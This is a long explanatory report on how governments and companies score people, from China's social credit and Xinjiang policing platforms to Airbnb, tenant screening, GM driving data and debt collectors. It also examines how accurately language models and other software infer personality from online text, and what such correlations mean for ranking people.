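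High scores brought users easier loans, discounts on shared cars and bicycles, hotel stays without a deposit and, for a time, faster visa applications. Low scores mostly meant going without these perks. Zhima's one direct link to the state was that it lowered the scores of people on the courts' defaulter list, so these debtors could lose perks such as deposit-free bicycle rental as well as the right to fly.

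The central bank had considered making Zhima part of the official credit system. In 2015 it let eight companies, including Ant and the internet company Tencent, prepare to issue personal credit scores. By 2017 it had decided not to license any of them, because they had a conflict of interest in rating customers they also sold goods and loans to, and because they were unwilling to share data with one another. It instead licensed a new joint company, Baihang Credit, in which each of the eight held 8% and a state-backed industry association held 36%. The central bank's own credit register, which had records on 990 million people by 2019, covers only finance and has no blacklist.

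Regulators later tightened the separation with a policy called "cutting direct connections", which requires platforms to pass personal data to lenders through a licensed credit agency. Scores like Zhima's continue outside the official system. In *On the Inclusive and Prudent Regulation of Platform Personal Credit Scores*, Yang warns that these scores still put privacy at risk by using unconventional data, may discriminate, and give companies a way around credit regulation. He recommends classifying each score by its function. A Zhima score works like a loyalty scheme when a hotel uses it to waive a deposit, but it could serve as a credit score if a lender relied on it.

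### Public approval

For *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019), Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users online and found that 80% approved or strongly approved of social credit, while only 1% disapproved. Approval was highest among respondents who were older, richer, better educated or urban. *Rating Citizens with China’s Social Credit System* suggests that people in China may start from different expectations about privacy than people in liberal democracies. People might also approve for practical reasons. Someone who has bought fake medicine or lent money to a cheat has good reason to want a public record of untrustworthy people, and the well-off respondents could expect to score well.

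However, the figure does not show approval of any particular system. More than 80% of Kostka's respondents used a commercial scheme such as Zhima, but only 7% said they belonged to one run by a local government. Many were therefore judging either a scheme that gave them shopping benefits or an official plan they knew mainly from the news. People may also hesitate to criticise the government, even in an anonymous survey.

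In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022), Xu, Kostka and Cao tested how limited information affects support for social credit. In an experiment with 750 students in three regions, those told that the state could use social credit for repression supported it significantly less. Telling others that it helps to maintain social order did not raise support. In a national survey of 2,028 internet users, support was higher among those who had learned about social credit from state media. The experiment is stronger evidence because it assigned information at random, whereas people who follow state media may already trust the government more. Students are not typical of the population, but the result suggests that censorship accounts for part of the approval that surveys find.

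### Sorting people in Xinjiang

The harshest documented ranking of people in China comes from its security forces and is separate from social credit. From 2016 the authorities built up a policing system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, a north-western region that is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. The system combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and officials' visits to people's homes.

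Human Rights Watch obtained the mobile app that officials used with the platform, reverse-engineered it, and published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). Officials used the app to record details such as a person's height, blood type and electricity use. The platform flagged people for lawful conduct, including using too much electricity, leaving home by the back door, avoiding the neighbours, or having any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, on their phone. An official then received an instruction to investigate the person and report back through the app. At the end of the visit, the official could also decide that the police should question the person further.

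Some neighbourhoods used a simpler ranking. In December 2017 the Associated Press described a form from a district of Urumqi, the regional capital, that graded Uyghur residents out of 100. It deducted 10 points each for being Uyghur, being aged 15 to 55, praying daily and having had a religious education. Officials then marked each resident as trusted, ordinary or not trusted. Most of these criteria concern who someone is or how they worship, so a resident could do little to improve the total.

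According to a bulletin among the leaked government documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps, and placed another 706 under criminal detention. The Chinese government has described the camps as vocational centres for preventing terrorism and said in December 2019 that all the trainees had graduated. The leaked documents do not show how many of the people flagged had planned any violence, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the platform was wrong.

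Surveillance systems outside Xinjiang were less integrated. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) analyzed some 76,000 government procurement notices from 2004 to 2020 and found that officials across the country were buying cameras and other equipment, but that coordination between systems was partial at best.

### How much AI the systems use

None of these systems required advanced AI. The courts' list is a database, and Rongcheng's scheme was a table of points. Even the app in Xinjiang followed fairly simple rules, such as that officials should investigate anyone driving a car registered to someone else. In 2021 MERICS judged social credit to be the least digitised of China's monitoring programmes because it depended heavily on human investigations, reports and decisions. This dependence also made it possible for officials to help friends and punish enemies.

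The courts have since improved their software for finding hidden assets. Cao reports that a unified platform followed in 2025, and more than ten agencies cooperate in tracking down debtors and their property. Finding money that people owe is a narrower task than judging them. The Supreme People's Court is also developing AI to assist judges, but it insists in its 2026 report that only a judge can be responsible for a decision.

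A study by Lin Jianxing, a Chinese legal scholar and doctoral candidate at Sichuan University, examines what AI would add to social ratings. It appeared in the *Journal of Sichuan Normal University* in October 2026. The South China Morning Post reported on it, and IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) summarises the findings. Lin describes systems in which algorithms turn people's online and offline activity into scores that officials use to assess risk and predict behaviour. He expects AI to improve these assessments and make government more efficient. But he warns that bad data or poorly designed models would produce unfair results, and that detailed profiles built from digital footprints could turn a tool for managing risk into one for monitoring people's behaviour.

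Lin also argues that a rating can affect how people fare with hospitals, lenders and government programmes even if it may not appear to change their legal rights or duties. If the law treats the rating as mere information, a person may have nothing to appeal against until another body refuses them a service. Lin therefore wants transparent procedures, reliable algorithms and clear limits on officials' power.

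His study is a legal analysis and does not report that a national AI score is in use. He describes the present system as fragmented and notes that only a limited number of cities rate their residents. He gives the benign example of a platform in Anhui province that combines government databases to find people on low incomes who may need welfare. A police force could use many of the same records to look for people it considers suspicious. The State Council has called for a gradual introduction of AI across government services.

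New laws may increase demand for such systems. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) discusses a law that took effect in mid-2026 and forbids parents to teach their children ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. It argues that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce rules that broad. This is a forecast, but the need for human labour has so far limited all but the simplest systems described here, because people had to read the reports, visit the homes and decide what the records meant.

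## Scores that companies give customers, tenants, workers and debtors

Companies in Europe and North America also score people, usually for a narrower purpose than a Chinese city government does and often without telling them. Nobody keeps a full list of these systems. The Dutch data protection regulator's report *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) notes that the public has only a limited view of which AI recruitment systems exist and which organisations use them. Outsiders learn about scores from investigations, surveys, lawsuits, companies' own statements and patents, and some of this evidence is much better than the rest. For example, a prosecutor who can demand documents may establish that a company sold data, while a patent shows only that someone devised a method and wanted to stop competitors from using it.

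### Shoppers and bar guests

Companies usually calculate customer value scores from their own records of purchases, returns and complaints, and can use the scores to decide who waits longest on the phone.

The company Patronscan scans identity cards at the doors of bars and clubs. According to the Independent Media Institute's *Alongside China’s, Which Social Credit Systems Are Developing?*, it flags high spenders as "VIPs" so that venues can give them preferential treatment, and it also flags troublemakers. A flag can last up to five years at one venue, or up to one year across every venue in the company's network. Someone who quarrels with a doorman at one bar could therefore be kept out of every other bar in the network for up to a year.

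Fraud scores estimate the chance that a buyer or account holder is cheating. An online shop might use the customer's device, delivery address, email account age and time of order. Similar data also help predict whether shoppers pay their bills. The Independent Media Institute names two sellers of such assessments: Trulioo, which checks identities and fraud risk in many countries, and Alessa, which alerts casinos when a visitor's behaviour triggers a risk score.

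Fraud scores have a clear business case, because a shop that ships goods against a stolen card loses them. But a shop, like Ines's letting agency, can profit from refusing a group of people even when most of them are honest. If the shop earns £20 on a genuine order and loses £80 on a fraudulent one, it makes more money by refusing orders with a 25% chance of fraud, although three out of four of those customers are honest.

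### Guests on Airbnb

On platforms where strangers deal with each other, people rate one another after a stay or a ride and can usually see these ratings. The home-rental platform Airbnb also makes an assessment that guests do not see. NDTV's *Airbnb Is Using AI To Predict Whether Guests Are Psychopaths* quotes the company as saying that it scores every reservation for risk before confirming it.

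In a patent titled *Determining trustworthiness and compatibility of a person*, Baveja, Dalvi and Das Sarma (2015) described a method they developed at a start-up named Trooly. The software finds documents about a person, derives measures of behaviour and personality from them, then combines these into a score for trustworthiness or for compatibility with someone else. Airbnb now owns the patent. EPIC's *In re Airbnb*, a summary of a complaint that the American privacy group filed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in February 2020, quotes details of the method. The documents can include blog posts, comments on websites and posts on social networks. The traits include conscientiousness, narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy, "goodness" and "badness". The warning signs include drug use, sex work, involvement in civil litigation and writing online "with negative language".

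Some of these signs have little to do with damaging a flat. Involvement in civil litigation, for example, covers both a tenant who sued to recover a deposit and the landlord who was sued. Other people's conduct can also affect a score. Airbnb itself obtained another patent with the same title, *Determining trustworthiness and compatibility of a person* (Baveja, Das Sarma and Dalvi, 2021). It describes a system that looks in a person's documents for attributes that match a dictionary of behaviour and personality, and that can adjust the person's score based on the score of someone who trusts them. Zhima Credit in China also counted social connections.

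EPIC alleges that Airbnb rates its customers with the patented method. Airbnb's spokesperson told Inverse that the company files many patents and does not necessarily implement "all or part of what's in them". However, Airbnb said on its website that it used predictive analytics and machine learning to evaluate users instantly. Airbnb has therefore acknowledged using a risk score, but it is unclear whether it has adopted the patent's idea of scoring personality traits.

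Consumer NZ reports that a woman named Renae tried to book a place in Sydney and found that Airbnb had banned her and closed her account. She had good reviews and no past disputes with hosts, and the company gave her no reason. Her case does not show that a trait score was to blame, but it is consistent with a rental platform having more reason than a shop to refuse people over small risks. If a platform earns $50 from a booking and loses $5,000 when a guest wrecks a flat, it breaks even at a risk of about 1%. At that threshold, it would turn away 99 harmless guests for every destructive one.

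Hosts have good reason to want some screening, since they are handing a stranger the keys to their home. That justifies checking whether a guest has wrecked a flat before, but it isn't evidence that software can identify such guests by the tone of their blog posts. A patent on the software isn't evidence of this either, because a patent office examines whether an invention is new, not whether its scores are right.

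### Tenants

Tenant-screening companies like the one in Ines's case typically combine credit records with court records of evictions and crimes. Some sell the landlord a recommendation to accept or decline instead of a score.

These systems are in use, and the best-known disputes about them concern errors and discrimination. According to the Independent Media Institute, the screening company RentGrow mistakenly blacklisted renters for years, which led to a consumer protection lawsuit in 2024. SafeRent, another screening company, faced a class action alleging that its score discriminated. Screening companies can easily make mistakes because court records often identify people by little more than a name. A company that matches records loosely can attach one Maria Garcia's eviction to another Maria Garcia's application.

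Landlords want to avoid tenants who stop paying, and small landlords in particular may not survive a long dispute. It is hard to say how much the scores help, because landlords never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have paid. As a result, the rejections always look justified.

### Drivers

The best-documented case of a company passing on customers' data for scoring involves General Motors (GM). From 2020 to 2024, GM sold the names, contact details, locations and driving data of hundreds of thousands of Californians to two data brokers, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy, Consumers Must Be in the Driver’s* (2026), which announced a settlement with GM on 8 May 2026. The driving data included speed, hard braking and rapid acceleration, according to the law firm Hunton (2026).

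GM collected the data through OnStar, a service that gives directions and can summon an ambulance after a crash. It kept the records long after OnStar needed them and then sold them. Both brokers meant to build a driver rating that car insurers could use to set prices. GM made about $20 million from the sales nationwide. It had stated in its privacy policy that it did not sell driving or location data, and that it would disclose such data for insurance only if the customer expressly directed it to.

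In 2024 the New York Times reported that carmakers, including GM, were sharing data on customers' driving with insurers, and that some insurers had raised rates as a result. The sale of this data did not raise premiums in California, probably because state law forbids insurers to use driving data to set rates, a protection that drivers elsewhere did not have.

GM agreed to pay $12.75 million, the largest penalty under California's consumer privacy law, though a court still had to approve the settlement when the state announced it. The settlement also requires GM to stop selling driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. Within 180 days, GM must delete the driving data it has kept, except for some limited internal uses, unless customers expressly agree to let it keep more. It must also ask the two brokers to delete their copies. CyberInsider reports that the FTC had already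 finalised a separate order against GM and OnStar in January.

Insurers have a serious argument for driving scores. Without them, a careful nineteen-year-old pays a high premium because other nineteen-year-olds crash. A record of how she drives could earn her a discount, and the prospect of a discount might make a careless driver slow down. But drivers won't slow down for a score they don't know about, and GM's customers didn't know about theirs. They also had no chance to explain, for example, that they had braked hard because a child ran into the road. Secret scoring could still have shifted costs from careful drivers to careless ones. California's account includes higher rates in other states and no lower ones, but the investigators were looking for increases, so we can't tell from it who gained.

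### How scores and records travel

The GM case shows how customer records usually become ratings. A company collects records to provide a service, and the customer agrees because the service is useful. The company keeps the records because storage is cheap, and later sells them to a data broker. The broker matches them by name and address to whatever else it holds on the same person, and turns the result into a product for a particular industry. The insurer that receives the rating may know nothing about the terms under which the driver first switched on OnStar, and the driver may never connect a higher premium with the car.

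A single broker can sell to several industries. LexisNexis builds risk profiles for landlords, employers and insurers from public records, court filings and data it gets from other companies, and the Independent Media Institute adds that people have few ways to dispute errors. A person could therefore lose a flat, a job and a cheap insurance policy because of one wrong entry. The landlord, employer and insurer might take their agreement as confirmation, although all three relied on the same source.

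Companies also share finished scores, which lose more context than raw records do when shared. A bar that receives a Patronscan flag from another venue learns that somebody objected to the guest, but it cannot tell from the flag alone whether the guest started a fight or annoyed a manager.

This trade is hard to follow because so many firms take part. California residents can send a single deletion request to more than 575 registered data brokers. Bloomberg Law's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026) notes that GM is registered as a data broker, which most people would not expect of a carmaker.

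### Job applicants

Employers buy tools that rank CVs, score video interviews or rate how applicants play short computer games. In a typical game, the player wins points by pumping up a balloon and loses them if it bursts, and the software uses the number of pumps to estimate how willing the player is to take risks. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that employers use game-based assessments to do a first screening of candidates, so a low score can end an application before anyone reads it.

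The regulator could not tell from the outside how some online assessments accurately predict whether a person suits a particular job. It also described an assessment that ranks candidates against each other and gives the employer more detailed results than it gives the candidate. Candidates cannot dispute a result that counted against them if they were not shown it. In the United States, job applicants have sued Eightfold, whose software rates candidates, over access to the reports about them.

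Some background-check firms also search applicants' public posts and report findings such as threats, slurs or mentions of drugs. They advertise this service openly, but it is much less clear how often employers reject someone because of a post, since rejected applicants rarely hear the reason.

Vendors promise faster hiring, and they can surely deliver it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens observes that applicants now use AI to polish their letters and CVs with almost no effort. This makes applications harder to tell apart and a quick filter more tempting. But any filter that removes most candidates before a person looks at them saves time, even a random draw. To justify a test, an employer would need to show that the people the test selects do better work than people chosen at random or by a simpler method, and for some of these products outsiders have seen no such proof.

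### Call-centre workers

Employers can keep scoring people every day after hiring them. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 700 call-centre workers in Britain and interviews with union representatives at eight call centres. In November 2025, 81.3% of the agents in telecoms and finance said their employer recorded their voice constantly. The recordings are typically fed into sentiment analysis software, which estimates how positive or negative a conversation is.

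Each call gets a score, which counts towards the worker's performance rating. According to the union representatives, the sentiment measures can change the variable part of someone's pay by up to 40%, though this figure does not come from payslips. For an agent on £2,000 a month, of which £300 is variable, that would be up to £120, or 6% of their total pay.

Employers say that call-scoring software is more consistent and objective than a supervisor. Supervisors used to listen to a few calls, while the software covers all of them and can also spot recurring problems that require training. The claim about consistency and objectivity is partly right, because scoring more calls reduces random error. If an agent's calls vary by about 15 points on a 100-point scale, a supervisor who picks five at random will typically miss the agent's true average by around 7 points (15 / √5). With 400 calls, the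 random error drops below 1 point (15 / √400).

Analysing more calls does not correct a mistake that the software makes every time. If it marks down a Glaswegian accent by 4 points, an agent with that accent loses 4 points on all 400 calls, and the result still looks very precise. Many of the representatives suspected that the software might be sensitive to accents or put neurodiverse workers at a disadvantage. Developers and managers replied that it analyses only the technical content of a conversation. Pannini and Benassi did not test the software, so neither claim is proven, and many managers seemed to know little about how the algorithms worked. Some workers had seen their scores fall without explanation after the software was introduced.

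In some call centres, agents can ask a manager to review a badly scored call. Agents felt less negative about the software where this was easy. Employers often consulted workers only after deciding to adopt the system, which left little chance to argue about whether the scores should affect pay.

### Debtors

In October 2026 the Dutch regulator published findings from a sample of debt collection agencies. The agencies use AI to estimate the chance of collecting a debt and to search registers and the internet for debtors' contact details, bank details, business information and social media activity, according to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026). They rank debtors using data that includes place of residence, credit score and payment history, according to Drimble's *Incassobureau`s zetten AI in om te bepalen of jij kunt betalen* (2026), which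 relays an article from the newspaper AD. Staff use the ranking to decide whom to approach first.

In an invented example, Sanne owes €3,000 and has a 10% chance of paying if someone calls her, while Joost owes €500 and has an 80% chance. The collector can expect €300 from calling Sanne and €400 from calling Joost, so it calls Joost, although he owes far less. Such a ranking orders debtors by their usefulness to the collector, in the sense used earlier for credit cards, and takes no account of their honesty.

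Scoring debtors by how likely they are to pay could be good for people who have nothing, because a collector that expects no money from them may leave them alone. But a collector cannot tell from payment history whether someone has money or is easily frightened. Someone who skips meals to pay every demand will look like an excellent prospect. Using place of residence makes the score depend partly on the neighbours' habits, and a holiday photo on social media may show a trip that a relative paid for. Credit scores already reflect missed payments, so a collector that also enters the payment history may count the same missed bill twice.

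The regulator accepted that AI speeds up the work but warned of wrong decisions, discrimination and unequal treatment. Board member Katja Mur said that debt collection can have serious consequences for people and that AI makes mistakes. The regulator wants every important decision to involve a human employee who can answer for the outcome. The press accounts name no agencies and give no sample size, so they show that the practice exists but not how common it is. In 2024 the Dutch government had already told parliament that AI in debt collection could carry risks, but it considered that rules were in place and left enforcement to the regulator.

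American collectors were slow to adopt the technology. Context's *AI set to transform debt collection in US, bias worries remain* reports that 60% of collection firms were considering AI tools, which could help them follow the rules and target their efforts, or could worsen bias and harassment. Creditors would benefit from recovering more money per call, but that would not show that the collectors had called the people who could best afford to pay.

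### The systems side by side

| Score | Main inputs | Output | Consequence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer value | Purchases, spending | Amount, tier or "VIP" flag | Better or worse service | Secondary reports on Patronscan |
| Fraud | Identity, device, behaviour | Risk score or alert | Refusal, closer checks | Secondary reports on vendors |
| Airbnb reservation risk | Not public in full | Risk score | Airbnb may refuse a booking | Company statement |
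| Airbnb personality traits | Posts, web pages, associates | Trustworthiness score | Unknown | Patents; EPIC alleges use |
| Tenant screening | Credit and court records | Score or recommendation | Refusal, larger deposit | Lawsuits, secondary reports |
| Driving | Speed, braking, acceleration, location | Driver rating for insurers | Higher premiums outside California | State investigation, press reports |
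| Recruitment games | Choices and reactions in play | Rating or rank | Early rejection | Dutch regulator |
| Call-centre sentiment | Recorded calls | Score per call | Up to 40% of variable pay | Worker survey, union interviews |
| Debt collection | Residence, credit score, payment history | Chance of collecting | Who gets approached first | Dutch regulator's sample, via the press |

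## How well character can be inferred from online traces

Airbnb's patents assume that software can find traits such as conscientiousness and "goodness" in what people write online. Researchers have tested similar ideas since the early 2010s, though mostly for personality rather than moral character. They usually use the Big Five, a standard model that rates people on openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They then compare the software's ratings with another measure of the same people, and the results depend on which measure they choose.

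### What counts as a right answer

Suppose a program reads Ines Moreau's posts and rates her as careless. To check the rating, researchers could ask Ines to fill in a personality questionnaire, ask her sister and colleagues to describe her, or record whether she pays her bills and turns up on time over the next year.

These checks can disagree. Ines knows her own worries and intentions, but *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* notes that questionnaires depend on people's insight into themselves and are open to biased answers. Her colleagues see what she does, but only at work. A letting agency cares about her conduct, but that also reflects her luck.

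Most studies measure character with questionnaires, which are inexpensive but measure extraversion better than honesty. A liar has good reason to claim to be honest, so a program that perfectly predicted everyone's answers from their online traces would rate such liars as honest.

Researchers report agreement as a correlation, written r. It is 0 when two measures are unrelated, 1 when they move together perfectly, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.

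### Facebook Likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) drew wide attention to the subject with *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. More than 58,000 Facebook users gave the researchers access to their Likes, which are the bands, films, products and other pages they had marked as liked. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, the researchers reduced about 55,000 different Likes to 100 components, which are combinations of Likes that tend to occur together. They used these components to predict each user's characteristics. For the Big Five personality traits, the predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.43, according to *Toward Psychoinformatics*.

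*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared personality predictions based on Facebook Likes with friends' judgments. The 86,220 volunteers had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. On average, the computer's ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for friends' ratings. The computer needed about 10 Likes to do better than a work colleague, 70 to do better than a friend and 300 to match a spouse.

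This does not quite mean that computers know people better than their friends do, because the program had learned from the questionnaire answers of thousands of other users, while each friend only filled in a short form. The program was therefore trained to predict how people describe themselves, and a friend may be a better judge of whether the description is true. However, the program's ratings predicted some facts about people's lives, such as substance use, better than their own ratings did, so it was not only reproducing their self-image.

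Other studies of digital footprints found weaker correlations than 0.56. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* summarises a meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, in which average correlations ranged from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

### Language models as judges of personality

The Likes program had to learn from people whose personality scores were already known. A language model can rate a stranger's personality from text without that training, so anyone with an account can use the method.

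Inferring character from ordinary posts works poorly. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of Facebook posts by 1,214 Italians, most of them under 26. The models' combined ratings correlated with scores on a ten-item personality questionnaire at 0.13 to 0.23, or 0.18 to 0.31 after correcting for the questionnaire's imprecision. The two models' ratings correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.58 to 0.83, so a company that checked one model's rating against the other's would often get a confirmation even if the rating was wrong.

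Interviews gave similar results. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model on transcripts of 518 American adults talking about recent events in their lives. The participants had also completed a questionnaire. No model's ratings of any Big Five trait correlated with the questionnaire at more than 0.25, and telling the models to reason step by step did not make them more accurate. In a separate check, GPT-4o mini gave nearly the same conscientiousness ratings on three runs, so repeating the request would not have exposed the errors.

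The models in the interview study rated too many people as highly agreeable and conscientious, while those in the Facebook study rated people too low on both traits. The studies also used different participants and models, so the kind of text may not be the only reason for the difference.

Diaries have produced much better results. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) had seven commercial models rate people from video diaries or from recordings of whatever was on their minds. The ratings agreed with self-reports about as well as friends' ratings usually do, or better, and also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. The University of Michigan's announcement, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, suggested that AI may understand people better than their family and friends do. It also acknowledged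 that the study, of just over 160 people, had not compared the models with friends or family directly.

Ringwald, Wright and others then looked at tendencies linked to mental disorders, such as detachment from other people and poor impulse control. For *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), 108 people made one-minute recordings about the most significant event of their day, on about 15 days each. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated the transcripts. Their average ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.42, close to the usual 0.43 to 0.45 for ratings by people who know the person.

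The diaries had several advantages over a digital footprint. The researchers asked participants to describe how they had behaved and felt, and participants rated themselves on the same days. GPT-4 also did fairly well in personality interviews that it conducted itself, where its ratings correlated with standard measures at up to 0.44 (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*). A company that reads someone's old posts has none of the diaries' advantages and can't ask questions, so the Facebook result is the better guide to what it can learn.

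Further training can raise the figures a lot. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, October 2026) tested models on the same interviews. GPT-5 mini reached 0.16 at best without further training. GPT-4.1 mini was trained on four-fifths of the interviews and reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness on the remaining fifth, but it still could not predict openness.

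The 0.72 may not carry over to other people. The interviews came from five earlier studies of quite different groups, including firefighters, first-year students and patients with multiple sclerosis, and each study used its own questions. If firefighters rate themselves as more conscientious than patients do, a model can score well just by identifying who is a firefighter. Testing on the held-out fifth could not rule this out, because it contained only about 100 people from the same five studies. A simpler model in the same paper predicted conscientiousness better when trained on 82 people than on 414. That would be odd if the model were detecting subtle signs of character, although untuned settings may also explain it.

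Some papers report accuracy above 90%. *From Post To Personality* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports 89% to 95% accuracy in predicting people's Myers-Briggs types, which divide everyone into two groups on each of four dimensions. But the posts came from a forum about personality types, where members may reveal their own type. Accuracy is also a poor guide when most people belong to the same group. One of the rival programs in the study classified people as "sensing" or "intuitive" with 86% accuracy, but it was barely better than chance at telling a random member of one group from a random member of the other.

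Newer models have superseded all of those in these studies. Newer models don't always do better, since GPT-5 mini scored lower on the interviews than the older GPT-4.1 mini. But both are small models, so these results may understate what the largest current models can do.

### What a correlation means for ranking people

A score that ranks people has to put them in the right order. If the trait and the score both follow a bell curve, the correlation between them determines how often the score does this.

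Pick two people at random, and take the difference between their true levels of the trait and the difference between their scores. These differences also correlate at r. The score has the pair in the right order if both differences are positive or both are negative. On suitably scaled axes, a plot of many such pairs forms a round cloud. One line through its centre marks where the true difference changes sign, and another marks where the score difference does. The pairs in the wrong order lie in two opposite wedges between these lines, and each wedge has an angle of arccos(r). Together they make up arccos(r)/π of the cloud, which leaves:

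chance of the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

At r = 0 this is 50%, the same as a coin toss. The table applies the formula to the results above and treats people's own questionnaire answers as the truth. Because the questionnaires are imprecise, the real chances may be somewhat higher.

| Evidence | Judge | r | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.13–0.23 | 54–57% |
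| Interviews | GPT-5 mini | 0.16 at best | 55% |
| Facebook Likes (2013) | Statistical model | 0.29–0.43 | 59–64% |
| Two weeks of diaries | Six language models | 0.42 | 64% |
| Knowing the person | Friends | 0.49 | 66% |
| Facebook Likes (2015) | Statistical model | 0.56 | 69% |
| Interviews, conscientiousness only | GPT-4.1 mini with further training | 0.72 | 76% |

Even a score that has a correlation of 0.4 with the trait it is meant to measure, which psychologists would consider respectable, ranks more than a third of pairs of people in the wrong order. Firms often use scores to reject the people at the bottom. If an employer uses such a score to reject the tenth of applicants with the lowest inferred conscientiousness, only about 27% of those rejected are really in the least conscientious tenth, and about 23% are more conscientious than average.

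Weak predictions can still be profitable. An advertiser who shows a million people a slightly better-chosen advert gains on average, and each mistake costs almost nothing. An employer may also gain on average, but an applicant who is wrongly rejected misses out on the job.

### Whether people have stable characters

These calculations assume that each person has a true level of the trait. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued about how far this assumption holds, and honesty was one of the first traits they tested.

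In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, pupils marked their own papers without knowing that the researchers had already copied their answers. Their *Studies in the Nature of Character*, published from 1928, reported that a child who cheated in one setting was often honest in another. The average correlation between different tests of honesty was only about 0.23.

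Walter Mischel extended the point to traits in general in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), finding that measures of a trait rarely correlated with conduct in a particular situation at more than about 0.30. In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris argued that few people have broad virtues such as honesty or compassion, and that they instead have narrower habits, such as being honest in exams. His evidence included a 1973 experiment in which Darley and Batson sent 40 theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in the greatest hurry.

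Defenders of traits, notably the psychologist Seymour Epstein in 1979, replied that a single act is a poor measure of anyone, just as a single exam question is a poor measure of knowledge of history. Averages over many acts are much steadier. If any two acts correlate at r, the average of k acts correlates with the average of another k acts at:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Some children in Hartshorne and May's studies were more honest than others overall, although the average correlation between two honesty tests was only 0.23. At that correlation, the average of nine tests would correlate with the average of nine others at 0.73, and with 20 tests in each set, this would rise to 0.86.

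Both sides can be right, because a person's average behaviour can be steady even when their next action is hard to predict. On the same assumptions, even an average over infinitely many tests would correlate with a single new test at no more than √0.23, or about 0.48. This matters to a letting agency, which wants to know whether an applicant will pay one particular rent.

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) took three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different discussion group. They had GPT-4o answer questionnaires on personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk as if it were the person who wrote each post. About 74% of the variation in the answers was between posts by the same person, with the other 26% between people. Harry and colleagues conclude that passing states, such as panic before a deadline, shape what people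 express in text more than lasting traits do.

The 74% includes GPT-4o's errors as well as changes in the writers. Harry and colleagues prepared the posts for GPT-4o in two ways, and the two methods' scores for the same trait correlated at just 0.06 on average. They argue that the changes are real because the split was similar for all 26 characteristics and for both methods. However, GPT-4o produced the final answers in each case, so its tendencies could have made the results look alike. The true share of passing states is probably lower than 74%, though the study shows how little one post reveals.

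Epstein's reply also applies here. If 26% of the variation is stable, the average of ten posts would correlate with the average of another ten at about 0.78. Digital footprints contain thousands of records, an advantage over a single interview, but more records help only if they come from different parts of a person's life. Someone who writes only in a support group for people in debt may sound anxious in every post, and the average would reliably measure only how they write there.

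Ratings can also be consistent over time but inaccurate. In the study of Italian Facebook users, the models' combined ratings from one year correlated with the next year's at 0.44 to 0.60, far more closely than with the questionnaire scores. The ratings reflected something lasting in how people wrote, but much of it was apparently not the trait they were supposed to measure.

### Different inputs, different personalities

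Commercial personality tools sometimes give the same person different scores when nothing relevant has changed. In *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring*, Rhea and colleagues (2022) audited two products for employers, Humantic AI and Crystal. Crystal often scored the same CV differently as a PDF than as plain text. Including a LinkedIn address in the CV could affect Humantic AI's result. The researchers concluded that neither product was a valid test of personality.

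In 2021, journalists at the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk tested software from Retorio, a Munich company that rated personality from short videos. Scores changed when an actress put on glasses or a headscarf, and when a bookshelf was added to a video's background. Retorio replied that such details also influence human interviewers. That may be true, but it undermines the case for replacing interviewers with software.

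In the same year, the reporter Hilke Schellmann tested another hiring tool, MyInterview, by answering its interview questions with a German Wikipedia article read aloud. The tool transcribed the German as meaningless English, rated her personality and scored her as a 73% match for the job.

These tests are a few years old, and the companies may have changed their products since. Language models can process German and both PDF and plain text, so they should avoid some of these failures, but they have others. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT-4's stated confidence in its personality ratings was a poor guide to whether they were right. An employer therefore can't rely on discarding ratings with low stated confidence to remove the wrong ones.

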